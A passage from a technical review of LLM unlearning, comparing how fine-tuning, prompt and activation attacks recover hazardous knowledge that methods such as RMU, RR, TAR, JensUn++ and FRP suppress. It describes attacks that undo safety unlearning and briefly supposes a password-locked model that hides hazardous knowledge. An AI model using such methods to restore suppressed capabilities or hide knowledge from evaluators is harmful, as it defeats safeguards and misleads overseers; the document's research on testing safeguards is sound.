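The higher multiple-choice score counts as recovery of stored knowledge, because a model needs some information about the answer to pick the right option more often, and the harmless text shouldn't have supplied it. The attack still mostly failed, because nobody can use a string of repeated tokens. But the attack that exploited knowledge of the altered layer recovered 73% of the lost writing quality with the same harmless text. The model had therefore kept much of what it needed to write the answers, and the ordinary attack had failed to reach it. Reporting only multiple-choice scores may exaggerate how useful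 a relearned model is, while reporting only written answers may miss knowledge the model still has.

### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, looked for signs inside the model that predict whether forgetting can be undone. They call forgetting catastrophic if the model also loses what it should have kept, and irreversible if a short fine-tuning run fails to restore the model's accuracy on the forget set. Ideal unlearning would be irreversible but not catastrophic.

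Their main measure, mean PCA distance, tracks how far representations have moved. At each layer they find the two directions along which the original model's representations vary most, and compute the average position of a set of texts along those directions. They do the same for the unlearned model, measure the distance between the two positions, and average it over all layers.

They then used gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set, to make Yi-6B unlearn 100 batches of text. The model's original accuracy on the forget set was 78.9%. For relearning, they trained the model on the forget set itself.

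| Learning rate | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning | PCA distance after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 9.6 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 11.5 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 133.2 |

Accuracy after unlearning is very low in every row, but the PCA distance distinguishes the one model that doesn't recover from those that do. That model is a poor example of erased knowledge, however, because it had lost the ability to do almost anything. Its accuracy on the retain set was 1.8% even after relearning, and it couldn't learn the forget set when trained on it directly.

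The relearning runs may have added to the damage. Xu and colleagues appear to have used the same learning rate for relearning as for unlearning, and the highest rate was destructive. In one run at that rate, with only six batches and a retain loss, accuracy on the forget set fell from 77.0% after unlearning to 61.6% after training on that same set. Relearning at a lower rate might have reversed some of the forgetting that they classify as irreversible.

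PCA distance doesn't predict recovery well across unlearning methods either. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent moved the model's representations about twice as far as negative preference optimisation did (2.56 compared with 1.26). But the model unlearned by gradient ascent was much easier to restore, recovering to 77.2% compared with 43.6%.

Xu and colleagues also compared sources of fine-tuning data, on a Yi-6B model whose accuracy had fallen to zero. The amounts are relative to the size of the forget set:

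| Amount of data | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

A small amount of the forget set restores far more accuracy than the same amount of unrelated text, but enough unrelated text also restores most of it. It's hard to tell how much of that recovery comes from the model regaining the forgotten material. The forget set was arXiv abstracts and code, and a model that has relearned to write ordinary English will presumably do better on any abstract, including ones it has never seen. A control model trained without the forget set would show how much better, but Xu and colleagues don't report one.

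Xu and colleagues found one method that came close to the ideal. The method, which updates only the most influential weights, cut Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 27.8%, and fine-tuning on unrelated text raised this only to 31.5%. But accuracy on the retain set had dropped from 65.5% to 51.4%. The attacker in this test also had no forget data, and in their main experiments a tenth of the forget set was enough to undo unlearning, so they are right to call this result only "seemingly irreversible".

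### Whether a close model still holds the knowledge

For RMU, the second premise is well supported, and the best evidence comes from attacks that involve no fine-tuning. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released. Its WMDP-Bio accuracy was 29.9%, against 64.4% for the original model. An adversarial prompt optimised on six of the benchmark's questions raised this to 53.9%, and altering the model's representations as it ran raised it to 64.7%. Neither attack changed the weights, so the model must still have held the knowledge. Fine-tuning on just ten retain-set examples also raised accuracy, to 61.6%.

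The same model shows why a failed probe is weak evidence that knowledge was removed. When Łucki and colleagues tried to read answers directly from its intermediate layers, the best layer gave 31.8% accuracy. RMU had disrupted the representations, so little could be read from them, but the weights still held what the model needed to answer.

The premise is not true of every close model, though. Gradient difference seems to have removed the birthdays from Llama-3-8B with little loss of accuracy on the retain set. A model can evidently keep what a retain loss protects while losing other facts, at least those it learned late and in isolation.

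Even that result depends on the attack. Deeb and Roger note that their test could miss knowledge if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, because recovering some facts would then not help recover the others. A comment under Roger's post *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* describes a more extreme case, in which a model resists fine-tuning and reveals its hazardous knowledge only when the prompt contains a password. Such a model would pass the test with all of the knowledge still in its weights. Researchers can currently check for this by looking at the weights only in very small networks, like those of Kodama and colleagues.

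## How quickly fine-tuning reverses safeguards that preserve capability

The third premise of the closeness argument is that a little fine-tuning brings back knowledge a model still holds. Che and colleagues tested this beyond RMU by attacking eight unlearning methods on the same model.

### Eight methods under attack

Che and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to forget hazardous biology. Each method used 1,600 passages from WMDP's biology forget set and up to 1,600 passages of Wikitext as its retain set. Three of the methods were RR, RMU and gradient difference. The other five were:

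- RMU+LAT, which adds adversarial disturbances to the model's internal activations during RMU training
- RepNoise, which pushes representations of harmful text towards random noise
- ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), which trains the model to imitate one that doesn't know the subject
- PB&J, which alters activations so as to hurt performance on the forget set while disturbing outputs on the retain set as little as possible
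- TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance), which rehearses fine-tuning attacks during training

The study covered 65 models: eight versions saved from each training run, plus a TAR model that TAR's developers had released. Of its eleven attacks, five changed only the prompt and six changed the model's activations or weights.

Of the nine variants of the fine-tuning attack, some used papers from the forget set, some used harmless biology papers and one used Wikitext. According to the main text, all nine stayed within 16 training steps and 128 examples. However, the appendix lists four of them with 400 examples and 25 to 50 steps, so some of the results below may come from these longer runs, which are still very short.

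The table shows the version of each method that Che and colleagues rated best before any attack. The MMLU and MT-Bench scores are also from before the attack, and the MT-Bench scores are divided by 10.

| Method | WMDP-Bio before attack | WMDP-Bio after best tampering attack | MMLU | MT-Bench | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| RR | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
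| ELM | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| RMU+LAT | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Tampering raised the original model's accuracy by only one point, so these attacks teach very little biology. The six safeguarded models that could still hold a conversation gained between 31 and 47 points. RR regained about 91% of the accuracy it had lost, and ELM regained all of it. The best prompt attack on RR reached an accuracy of only 0.28, so testing with prompts alone would have given very different results.

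These scores come from multiple-choice tests, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the attacker has a usable assistant, as Hu and colleagues' attack on RMU showed.

### The unlearning score and the case of TAR

The last column combines how much hazardous knowledge a method suppressed with how much general ability it cost. If M is the original model and M′ the unlearned one, the score is

S = ([W(M) − W(M′)] − [U(M) − U(M′)]) / [W(M) − W(guessing)]

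W is accuracy on WMDP-Bio, where guessing scores about 0.25. U measures general ability as a weighted average of scores on MMLU (one quarter), AGIEval, another multiple-choice test (one quarter), and MT-Bench (one half). A model scores 1 if its WMDP-Bio accuracy falls to the level of guessing and it loses no general ability.

RR lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy by 0.44 and general ability by 0.01, for a score of (0.44 − 0.01)/0.45, or 0.96. TAR lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy by almost as much, 0.42, but it also lowered general ability by 0.38, mostly because of MT-Bench. Its score is (0.42 − 0.38)/0.45, or 0.09.

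The score doesn't include the effect of attacks, so RR scores highest even though attacks reverse it almost completely. Recalculating the score with accuracy after the attack gives 0.16 for RMU, 0.07 for RR and −0.09 for TAR. None of the three comes close to withstanding attacks while keeping the model useful.

TAR did resist fine-tuning. Che and colleagues report that only one of the nine fine-tuning attacks raised its accuracy by more than 10 points, although their results table puts the largest gain at 8 points. They call this resistance "unremarkable" because the model had lost so much of its general ability. That judgement is fair for a developer who wants to release a working model, since few people would use one that scores 0.12 on MT-Bench.

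The TAR result is more interesting for the closeness argument, especially when compared with gradient difference. The two models were about equally bad at conversation and had similar MMLU scores, yet the gradient difference model regained 93% of its lost WMDP-Bio accuracy after the attack, while the TAR model regained only 19%. Damaging a model's fluency evidently isn't enough to make a safeguard last. An inability to answer multiple-choice questions doesn't fully explain the TAR model's low score after the attack, because it still answered 54% of MMLU questions correctly.

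### Recovery after a single step

The shortest attack made one update to the weights, calculated from 64 passages of harmless biology. It raised WMDP-Bio accuracy by more than 25 points on six of the eight methods.

A single update is unlikely to teach a model the answers to hundreds of questions that the passages don't cover. Those six models must already have had the knowledge, and the safeguard was blocking its use. The result supports the second premise as well as the third.

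Che and colleagues found much the same result for behaviour. They attacked eight versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained to refuse harmful requests, including the RR model that Zou and colleagues released. Fine-tuning on 16 to 64 examples of compliance was among the most effective attacks.

### Unlearning compared with refusal training

Fine-tuning on ten general-biology examples from the retain set undid most of RMU's effect on Zephyr-7B. Łucki and colleagues describe these examples as unrelated to the hazardous knowledge, which is true only in the sense that they shouldn't contain the answers.

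The same experiments included two other safeguards. One was negative preference optimisation (NPO) with a retain loss, and the other used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train the model to refuse questions on the hazardous topics. The original model scored 64.4% on WMDP-Bio and 58.1% on MMLU.

| | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU before attack | 57.1% | 52.1% | 49.7% |
| WMDP-Bio before attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
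| WMDP-Bio after 10 general biology examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| WMDP-Bio after 5 forget-set examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |

All three models recovered fully after fine-tuning on 1,000 general biology examples. On this evidence, unlearning gives little more protection against fine-tuning than ordinary refusal training, and RMU gives less.

RMU preserved the most general ability and was the easiest to reverse, as the closeness argument predicts. DPO fits the argument less well, because it lost more MMLU accuracy than NPO but was easier to reverse. Łucki and colleagues suspect that NPO lasted longer because its loss, like gradient ascent, lowers the probability of the hazardous answers. If so, how easily fine-tuning reverses a safeguard depends on the kind of forget loss as well as the amount of capability lost.

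### Recovery from Wikipedia articles

General biology is still closely related to the unlearned subject. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) tested whether fine-tuning on Wikitext could also reverse unlearning. They compared RMU and ELM with their new method, K-FADE.

K-FADE has no separate retain loss that pulls against the forget loss. It builds the protection of the retain set into each update. If δ is a small change to the weights, the resulting KL divergence on the retain set is approximately

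KL ≈ ½ · δᵀGδ

The matrix G measures how strongly the model's outputs on the retain set respond to changes in the weights. K-FADE multiplies the gradient of its forget objective by the inverse of G, which favours weight changes that barely affect those outputs.

Suppose a model has two weights, and G has 100 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Changing the first weight by 0.1 gives a divergence of ½ × 100 × 0.01, or 0.5. The second weight can change by 10 for the same divergence. If the forget objective pushes equally on both, K-FADE moves the second weight 10,000 times as far as the first. (The real method approximates G, which would otherwise be far too large to store, and adds a small term that keeps the inverse stable.)

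The three methods suppressed biology about equally on Zephyr-7B, so the comparison is cleaner than most. The last column gives the average KL divergence from the original model on answers to 30,000 everyday instructions.

| | WMDP-Bio | MMLU | MT-Bench (out of 10) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3% | 58.4% | 7.2 | 0 |
| ELM | 29.8% | 56.7% | 6.86 | 0.067 |
| RMU | 30.4% | 57.5% | 6.71 | 0.053 |
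| K-FADE | 30.1% | 57.2% | 6.91 | 0.029 |

McKinney and colleagues then fine-tuned every weight for 200 steps, with eight examples per step. Fine-tuning on Wikitext alone returned the RMU and ELM models to the original model's WMDP-Bio score. K-FADE resisted fine-tuning on Wikitext best, but fine-tuning on harmless virology and biology papers reversed it too. Its developers say it doesn't protect open-weight models.

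The K-FADE model had the outputs closest to the original's, yet it was the hardest to reverse with Wikitext. We would expect the opposite if closeness in outputs caused easy reversal. One possible explanation is that K-FADE used Wikitext to calculate G. It selected changes that barely affected the model's predictions on that text, so training on the same text would do little to undo them, while training on virology papers would do much more.

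A company can also store K-FADE's original update and add it again after a customer's fine-tuning, but this helps only if no one else has the weights. Adding the update again restored part of the unlearning effect, even when the fine-tuning had used the forget set, and it worked better with K-FADE than with RMU or ELM.

### A safeguard that harmless data barely reverse

The clearest evidence in the other direction comes from Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*. They made three models forget 25 facts about each of four topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship.

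Their method, JensUn++, trains the model to refuse questions about these facts. Half the time the refusal comes immediately, and otherwise it follows the beginning of the correct answer, so the model also learns to stop partway through an answer. The retain loss compares the model's output probabilities with the original model's, using a symmetric variant of KL divergence. JensUn++ is therefore an output-level safeguard, but it preserves capability in much the same way as the other methods.

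The retain set is unusually demanding. It includes questions that resemble the forbidden ones in form, such as how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 metres. It also includes harmless uses of the same words, such as questions about the depth of the ocean trench Challenger Deep.

Peleg and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned models for ten passes through the same retain set they had used for unlearning, or roughly 2,200 steps with all four topics together. The table gives the percentage of forbidden facts that each model revealed before and after this fine-tuning. The measure is strict because a fact counts as revealed if the model states it in response to any one of many differently worded questions.

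| | Llama-3.2-3B | Ministral-3-3B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95 | 88 | 89 |
| Gradient difference | 38 → 62 | 36 → 53 | 53 → 57 |
| NPO | 35 → 51 | 62 → 54 | 43 → 39 |
| PDU | 62 → 66 | 64 → 71 | 38 → 62 |
| JensUn | 8 → 18 | 20 → 45 | 4 → 20 |
| JensUn++ | 8 → 11 | 0 → 23 | 10 → 12 |

JensUn is the earlier version of JensUn++, and PDU treats unlearning as a constrained optimisation problem. With JensUn++, very few facts came back after fine-tuning on two of the three models, and about a quarter did on Ministral. With NPO, two of the three models produced slightly fewer facts after fine-tuning than before.

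The fine-tuning was strong enough to change the model's answers. The Llama model that JensUn++ produced answered 47% of the retain questions correctly before fine-tuning and 98% afterwards. It learned many new facts but still refused to answer questions about the old ones.

Unlearning also left the models' original capabilities mostly intact. On MMLU, all three JensUn++ models scored at least as high as the originals. But on harmless facts about the people and objects in the forbidden topics, accuracy fell from 44% to 36% for Llama and from 39% to 23% for Ministral.

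This result has important limits. The attacker used no forbidden facts, and those facts were few and narrow compared with a field such as virology. The relearning test also left out RMU, which had failed before any attack. On the Challenger topic, the RMU model still gave every fact in response to at least one wording of the question.

### Why harmless data restore more in some tests than in others

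The topic of the harmless data matters a great deal for methods such as RMU. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. After RMU training, Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity was unchanged on Wikitext, but it rose about 10,000-fold on the forget set and about 100-fold on harmless texts from the same fields as the forget set.

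An RMU model makes very large errors on harmless biology text. Fine-tuning on that text corrects them and probably also repairs the model's processing of hazardous biology, because the two kinds of text share so much vocabulary. There is far less to correct when fine-tuning on Wikitext.

Peleg and colleagues observed behavior that fits this explanation. After they trained a model with RMU on a simpler version of their Challenger dataset, it produced gibberish on all ten harmless questions containing the word "Challenger", including one about the Dodge car. When the word was written with a lower-case "c", the model's answers looked normal. If a model trained with RMU reacts to biological terms in the same way, ordinary biology papers will trigger the reaction repeatedly, and fine-tuning on them will remove it.

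*Beyond Forgetting* reports that models trained with RMU-family methods fully recovered the suppressed knowledge after fine-tuning on a small number of samples from the forget set or relevant to it, while irrelevant samples produced no recovery. Samples from one hazardous field also restored knowledge of the other, so biology texts could restore cybersecurity knowledge. The fine-tuning apparently disabled something that both kinds of suppression shared.

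The subject of the training text alone can't explain why Wikitext fully restored the RMU model that McKinney and colleagues tested. The amount of training may be part of the answer. Their run used 1,600 examples, and Xu and colleagues found that unrelated text restored much of the lost accuracy in large amounts but none in small amounts. RMU also seems to depend on few weights. When Łucki and colleagues removed the 0.9% of weights most responsible for its effect, WMDP-Bio accuracy rose from 29.9% to 54.0%. A few hundred steps of training on any data might undo such a safeguard.

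During unlearning, JensUn++ pairs each forbidden question with a harmless question of the same form, so the model can't learn to refuse based on phrasing. Later training on those harmless questions therefore doesn't teach it to stop refusing the forbidden ones. By contrast, Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning on TOFU had mostly suppressed a stock phrase, which training on the retain set restored.

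### Whether surviving knowledge always comes back quickly

The third premise is well supported for RMU, since fine-tuning on a handful of biology examples is enough to bring back the surviving knowledge. The single-step attack suggests the same is true of most of the other methods that Che and colleagues tested. A developer who releases the weights of a model protected by RR, RMU or ELM should expect an attacker with a little relevant text to undo the protection almost at once.

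Fine-tuning may not always quickly reverse a safeguard that leaves knowledge in the weights. JensUn++ trains a model to refuse, which gives no reason to think the forbidden facts have left its weights, yet thousands of fine-tuning steps on harmless data recovered few of them. No one has tested whether fine-tuning on a few of the forbidden facts would bring back the rest, so this result is evidence only against quick recovery from harmless data.

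TAR might be a stronger counterexample, since it also withstood almost all of the attacks that used hazardous papers. But it counts as one only if the knowledge is still in the model, and we can't tell that from the scores in the table. TAR might also have withstood the attacks by making the model worse at learning anything, which Che and colleagues didn't test.

### Why the pattern doesn't show that the retain loss is to blame

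In the results of Che and colleagues, every method that preserved fluency was easy to reverse. The presence of a retain loss can't explain why these methods were less resistant than others, because TAR and gradient difference also had retain terms. TAR, the most resistant of the eight methods, had two, one for representations and one for predictions.

The methods also differ in their forget losses, the layers they change and how long they train. RR, ELM and gradient difference used LoRA, while the others trained weights directly. Stronger training could plausibly damage a model more and also make its safeguard harder to remove. Capability loss and resistance would then be correlated even if neither caused the other.

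From each run, Che and colleagues attacked the version with the highest unlearning score, which is higher for models that keep their general ability. A later version with a lower score might or might not have resisted the attack longer.

Small details outside the retain loss can greatly affect how much fine-tuning recovers. Peleg and colleagues trained two JensUn++ models on the Challenger facts with the same retain loss. One learned to begin its refusals with "Unfortunately," and the other with "I am unable to verify this information." Fine-tuning on the retain set raised the share of facts revealed from zero to 16% in the first model and from 8% to 48% in the second.

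A fair test would keep the method and data the same and vary only the retain coefficient, then attack models that had suppressed the knowledge equally well. In the nearest experiment so far, Deeb and Roger weakened the retain coefficient in RMU, and fine-tuning still brought the knowledge back.

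## Whether distance from the original weights explains resistance

Siddiqui and colleagues argue that fine-tuning reverses unlearning so easily because the weights of most unlearned models stay close to the original weights. Their evidence comes from small image classifiers, which they could retrain without the forgotten data as a control.

### Forgotten images that come back

Siddiqui and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a classifier with about 11 million weights, on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. They then tried to make it forget 500 airplane images, a tenth of that class. They chose the most atypical ones because a classifier recognises an ordinary airplane whether or not it trained on that picture, but is far more likely to recognise an atypical one if it did.

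A control model retrained without the 500 images classified about half of them correctly. Several unlearned models scored about the same, so by that measure unlearning had worked. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned all the models for ten passes through the retain set, which contained none of the forgotten images. The control's accuracy on the 500 images stayed near 50%, but the accuracy of some unlearned models rose to nearly 100%. The methods used to unlearn these models included RR's circuit-breaker loss, random labels, and SCRUB, which pushes predictions away from the original model's on the forget set and keeps them close on the retain set.

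The unlearned models must therefore have kept the information needed to recognise the forgotten images. The result was similar when the 500 atypical images came from all ten classes. Fine-tuning on images the models had not been trained on led to somewhat less recovery, which suggests that recovery depends partly on reusing the original training data.

### Distance and barriers

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for a property of the weights that would predict which models recover. One candidate was weight distance:

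‖θ_u − θ_0‖₂ = √(sum of the squared changes in all the weights)

Models unlearned with SCRUB, random labels or the circuit-breaker loss had weights (θ_u) only a short distance from the original model's weights (θ_0). The more resistant of the existing methods moved the weights further. One of these, called Catastrophic Forgetting, simply continues training on the retain set with weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step.

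The other candidate was linear mode connectivity, which concerns what lies between two models. To test it, one mixes their weights in varying proportions,

θ(t) = (1 − t)·θ_0 + t·θ_u

and measures how well each mixture performs. The two models are linearly connected if the loss never rises above the straight line between the losses at either end. A hump in between is a barrier. In the two-weight network y = w₂·w₁·x, for example, the weights (2, 3) and (−2, −3) both give y = 6x. Halfway between them, both weights are zero and the output is always zero, so a barrier separates two models that behave identically.

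Siddiqui and colleagues found no barrier between the original classifier and the SCRUB model, but they found barriers separating the original from the retrained control and from the more resistant models.

### Three ways to move a model away

They turned these observations into three unlearning methods:

- Weight Distortion adds random noise to every weight and then fine-tunes the model on the retain set. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, so it moves a model with 11 million weights by about 0.02 × √11,000,000, or 66.
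- Weight Dist Reg lowers the loss on the retain set while directly maximising the distance from the original weights.
- Connectivity-Based Fine-Tuning (CBFT) tries to build a barrier. It raises the loss at the midpoint between the original model and the current one, while lowering the current model's loss on the retain set.

Weight Distortion and Weight Dist Reg moved the weights furthest from their original values and resisted relearning much better than earlier methods. CBFT produced a larger barrier than other methods, but it moved the weights relatively little and resisted relearning less. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore consider distance the more reliable predictor, although CBFT resisted well on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Weight Dist Reg and CBFT also made a model more resistant when applied after the circuit-breaker loss.

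The most resistant methods had the lowest test accuracy. The table gives results for two methods on CIFAR-10, before and after fine-tuning on the retain set alone:

| Method | Passes of unlearning | Test accuracy | Forget-set accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic Forgetting | 1 | 93.8% → 93.7% | 100% → 100% |
| Catastrophic Forgetting | 100 | 88.2% → 92.8% | 41.8% → 66.1% |
| Weight Distortion | 1 | 84.5% → 90.1% | 43.5% → 61.1% |
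| Weight Distortion | 100 | 86.0% → 89.6% | 45.8% → 58.6% |

Part of the loss in test accuracy is temporary. After 100 passes of Catastrophic Forgetting, the attack restored most of the lost accuracy but only some of the forgotten images. A developer also has the retain set and could do this fine-tuning before releasing the model. Weight Distortion caused a more lasting loss, as its test accuracy stayed about four points below that of a barely changed model.

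The retrained control shows that a model can resist relearning without losing accuracy. On Imagenette, a dataset of larger photographs, the control had the highest test accuracy before the attack (87.3%) and the lowest forget-set accuracy after it (63.5%). The corresponding figures for Weight Dist Reg were 83.7% and 73.9%. The control needs the compute of a full training run, but its accuracy suggests that the new methods lose accuracy because of how they move the weights.

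How well Weight Dist Reg resists relearning also depends on its settings. When Siddiqui and colleagues used the same settings on ResNet-34, which is about twice as large, the unlearned model no longer resisted relearning.

### An illustration with a single direction

A toy example illustrates how distance and resistance could go together without one causing the other.

Suppose unlearning moves a model's weights by an amount δ along a single direction. A constant forgetting pressure g = 1 pushes δ up, while a retain penalty of ½λa²δ² holds it back. λ is the retain coefficient, and a measures how strongly movement in this direction affects the retain data. Training settles where the two forces balance:

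λa²δ = g, so δ = g/(λa²)

An attacker then trains on the retain data alone. The slope of the retain loss is a²δ, so with a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies δ by (1 − 0.1a²). The table shows how much of the displacement remains after 22 steps.

| Effect on retain data (a) | Retain coefficient (λ) | Displacement after unlearning (δ) | Share left after 22 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% |
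| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 100 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1 | 98% |

For a given direction of change from the original weights, the retain coefficient determines how far the model moves. The speed at which retain-only training reverses the change depends only on the direction, so two models at the same distance can differ greatly in resistance.

Of the two models in the λ = 1 rows, the one that moved in the direction the retain data barely uses went 100 times as far and kept almost all of its displacement. Distance predicts resistance perfectly across these two models alone, but the direction of movement is responsible for both the distance and the resistance.

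Greater distance slows recovery a little in this example. Suppose the knowledge returns once δ falls below 0.1. With a = 1, this takes 22 steps from a distance of 1 and 66 steps from a distance of 100. With a = 0.1, it takes about 2,300 steps from a distance of 1. An attacker who has some of the forget set can avoid this delay, because training on that data directly counteracts the change.

Real networks have billions of directions and more complicated losses, but some research supports parts of this picture. Maheri, Cadet and colleagues (2025), in *WARP*, also expect a larger retain coefficient to keep the weights closer to the original. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) analyses a linear model and finds that fine-tuning on the retain set does not remove the directions associated with the forget set. After such fine-tuning, the unlearned model can agree with a retrained one on every retain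 example but disagree with it on similar inputs.

Kodama and colleagues erased one logical rule from their tiny networks, then fine-tuned the networks on unrelated rules and tracked how the weights moved during recovery. Between 96% and 100% of the average movement lay along the line that erasure had followed. Random drift would have moved the weights in many other directions, so the unrelated rules evidently pulled them back towards their old values, as the retain data does in the toy example when a = 1.

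### Scoring which weights moved

Chen and colleagues apply a similar idea to language models. A linear layer computes each output y_i as the sum of W_ij·x_j over its inputs, so the slope of the loss with respect to a weight is

∂L/∂W_ij = (∂L/∂y_i)·x_j

If the input x_j is close to zero on all the retain text, fine-tuning on that text hardly changes the weight W_ij, so a safeguard that altered this weight survives. The argument is weaker if the attacker also has forget data, because that data makes x_j large again.

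Their score, the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG), measures whether unlearning changed weights of this kind. It compares the typical size of each input on forget text, x_j^f, with its typical size on retain text, x_j^r, and gives every weight two importance values:

F_ij = |W_ij|·x_j^f / x_j^r and R_ij = |W_ij|·x_j^r / x_j^f

(A tiny constant in each denominator prevents division by zero.) If D holds the squared change in each weight, then

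FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

Suppose a layer has two weights of size 1. The first weight's input is 2 on forget text and 1 on retain text, and the second weight's input is 1 on forget text and 2 on retain text. Then F = (2, 0.5) and R = (0.5, 2). Changing only the first weight gives a FRAG score of 0.97 − 0.24 = 0.73, and changing both equally gives zero. Making either change ten times larger does not change the score, so FRAG does not depend on distance from the original weights.

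To compare the two predictors, Chen and colleagues unlearned TOFU authors from Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They used five methods and three sizes of forget set, which gave 30 models. They fine-tuned each model for one pass over the combined forget and retain sets. They measured recovery by extraction strength, which is 0.8 if the model needs only the first 20% of an answer to reproduce the rest.

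The next table gives Spearman correlations, which compare a predictor's ranking of the models with their ranking by how much they recovered. A perfect predictor of resistance would score −1 and a useless one about 0.

| | Weight distance | FRAG |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 models | −0.36 | −0.78 |
| Without their own pruning method (24 models) | −0.10 | −0.74 |

These figures are bad for distance. On the larger model without their own method, the correlation even had the wrong sign, at +0.13.

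However, the case for FRAG is weaker than the table suggests. Chen and colleagues also list scores for individual models. Across the 24 models, those scores give a rank correlation of −0.10 for distance, which matches the table, but only about −0.3 for FRAG. Rounding can't account for the difference from the table's FRAG value.

FRAG also predicts resistance poorly among methods that adjust nearly all the weights a little. RMU had a higher average FRAG score than gradient difference or NPO on both models, yet it showed the most recovery. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the score ranks such methods only coarsely. It is better at distinguishing them from methods that make large changes to a few selected weights.

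### Pruned models that are also far away

Chen and colleagues built their own method, Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP), on the same principle. FRP zeroes weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the retain set. It usually removes 3% of the weights in the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process each token separately.

FRP was much harder to reverse than the methods that adjust all the weights. On the 1-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning on the forget and retain sets raised extraction strength by an average of 0.05 for FRP and 0.64 for RMU. But the FRP models were also over a hundred times farther from the original model, at about 111 compared with 0.6 to 0.8 for RMU, NPO and gradient difference. The result therefore fits Siddiqui and colleagues' explanation as well as it fits FRAG.

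A comparison with Selective Pruning, an older method that removes whole neurons, helps separate the two explanations. Usefulness here is a combined score on material the model should remember.

| | Distance | Usefulness before attack | Rise in extraction strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Pruning, 2.5% of weights | 86 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| FRP, 1.5% of weights | 89 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Selective Pruning, 5% of weights | 120 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
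| FRP, 4% of weights | 123 | 0.37 | 0.05 |

At equal distance, FRP models recovered less than half as much as Selective Pruning models, but they were also less useful. The two middle rows make a fairer comparison because the FRP model there is nearly as useful as the Selective Pruning model. It recovered only about half as much even though it is closer to the original, so distance can't explain the difference.

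Retrained models provide stronger evidence that resistance doesn't require a great distance. In the test with the largest forget set, a 1-billion-parameter model that had never seen the forgotten authors was 3.3 from the original, compared with 111 for FRP. After ten training passes through the forget and retain sets, the retrained model's extraction strength was 0.37, while FRP's was 0.75 and RMU's was almost 1.0. FRP and the retrained model started at the same level, so FRP probably kept some of the knowledge despite moving more than 30 times as far. The retrained model was further from the original than the RMU model (1.3), so Siddiqui and colleagues' ordering holds for that pair.

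Moving a model's weights far from the originals doesn't guarantee that it has forgotten anything, either. Chen and colleagues added random noise to the MLP weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and compared the noised model with unlearned versions of the same model. The attack used only retain data.

| | Distance | WMDP cybersecurity, before → after attack | MMLU before attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 58.3% → 58.1% | 78.8% |
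| RMU | 26 | 47.9% → 55.2% | 78.2% |
| Selective Pruning | 464 | 51.5% → 51.3% | 76.4% |
| Random noise | 404 | 56.2% → 53.5% | 74.0% |
| FRP | 443 | 42.9% → 41.7% | 66.8% |

The noisy model moved far from the original weights and then appeared to resist fine-tuning, but only because it had kept nearly all its hazardous knowledge, so there was almost nothing to recover.

Ataee and Triantafillou attacked 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Models that unlearning had barely changed had nothing to regain, and those whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little. The RMU and Adaptive RMU models had neither problem, and they regained 27 and 30 percentage points respectively.

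FRP did resist reversal on this test, but it lowered MMLU by 12 points, and the model could still answer many more of the cybersecurity questions correctly than it would by guessing. On Zephyr-7B, FRP cut MMLU from 58.6% to 53.3%, and fine-tuning on retain data raised cybersecurity accuracy from 34.4% to 37.6%. RMU kept MMLU at 57.4%, but its cybersecurity accuracy rose from 27.0% to 42.4% after fine-tuning.

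The trade-off looks better for FRP on TOFU. When Chen and colleagues varied the strength of both methods and compared models of similar usefulness, the RMU models recovered 1.9 to 4.9 times as much as the FRP models. For a given loss of ability, it seems to matter which weights a safeguard changes.

### Moving the weights without losing accuracy

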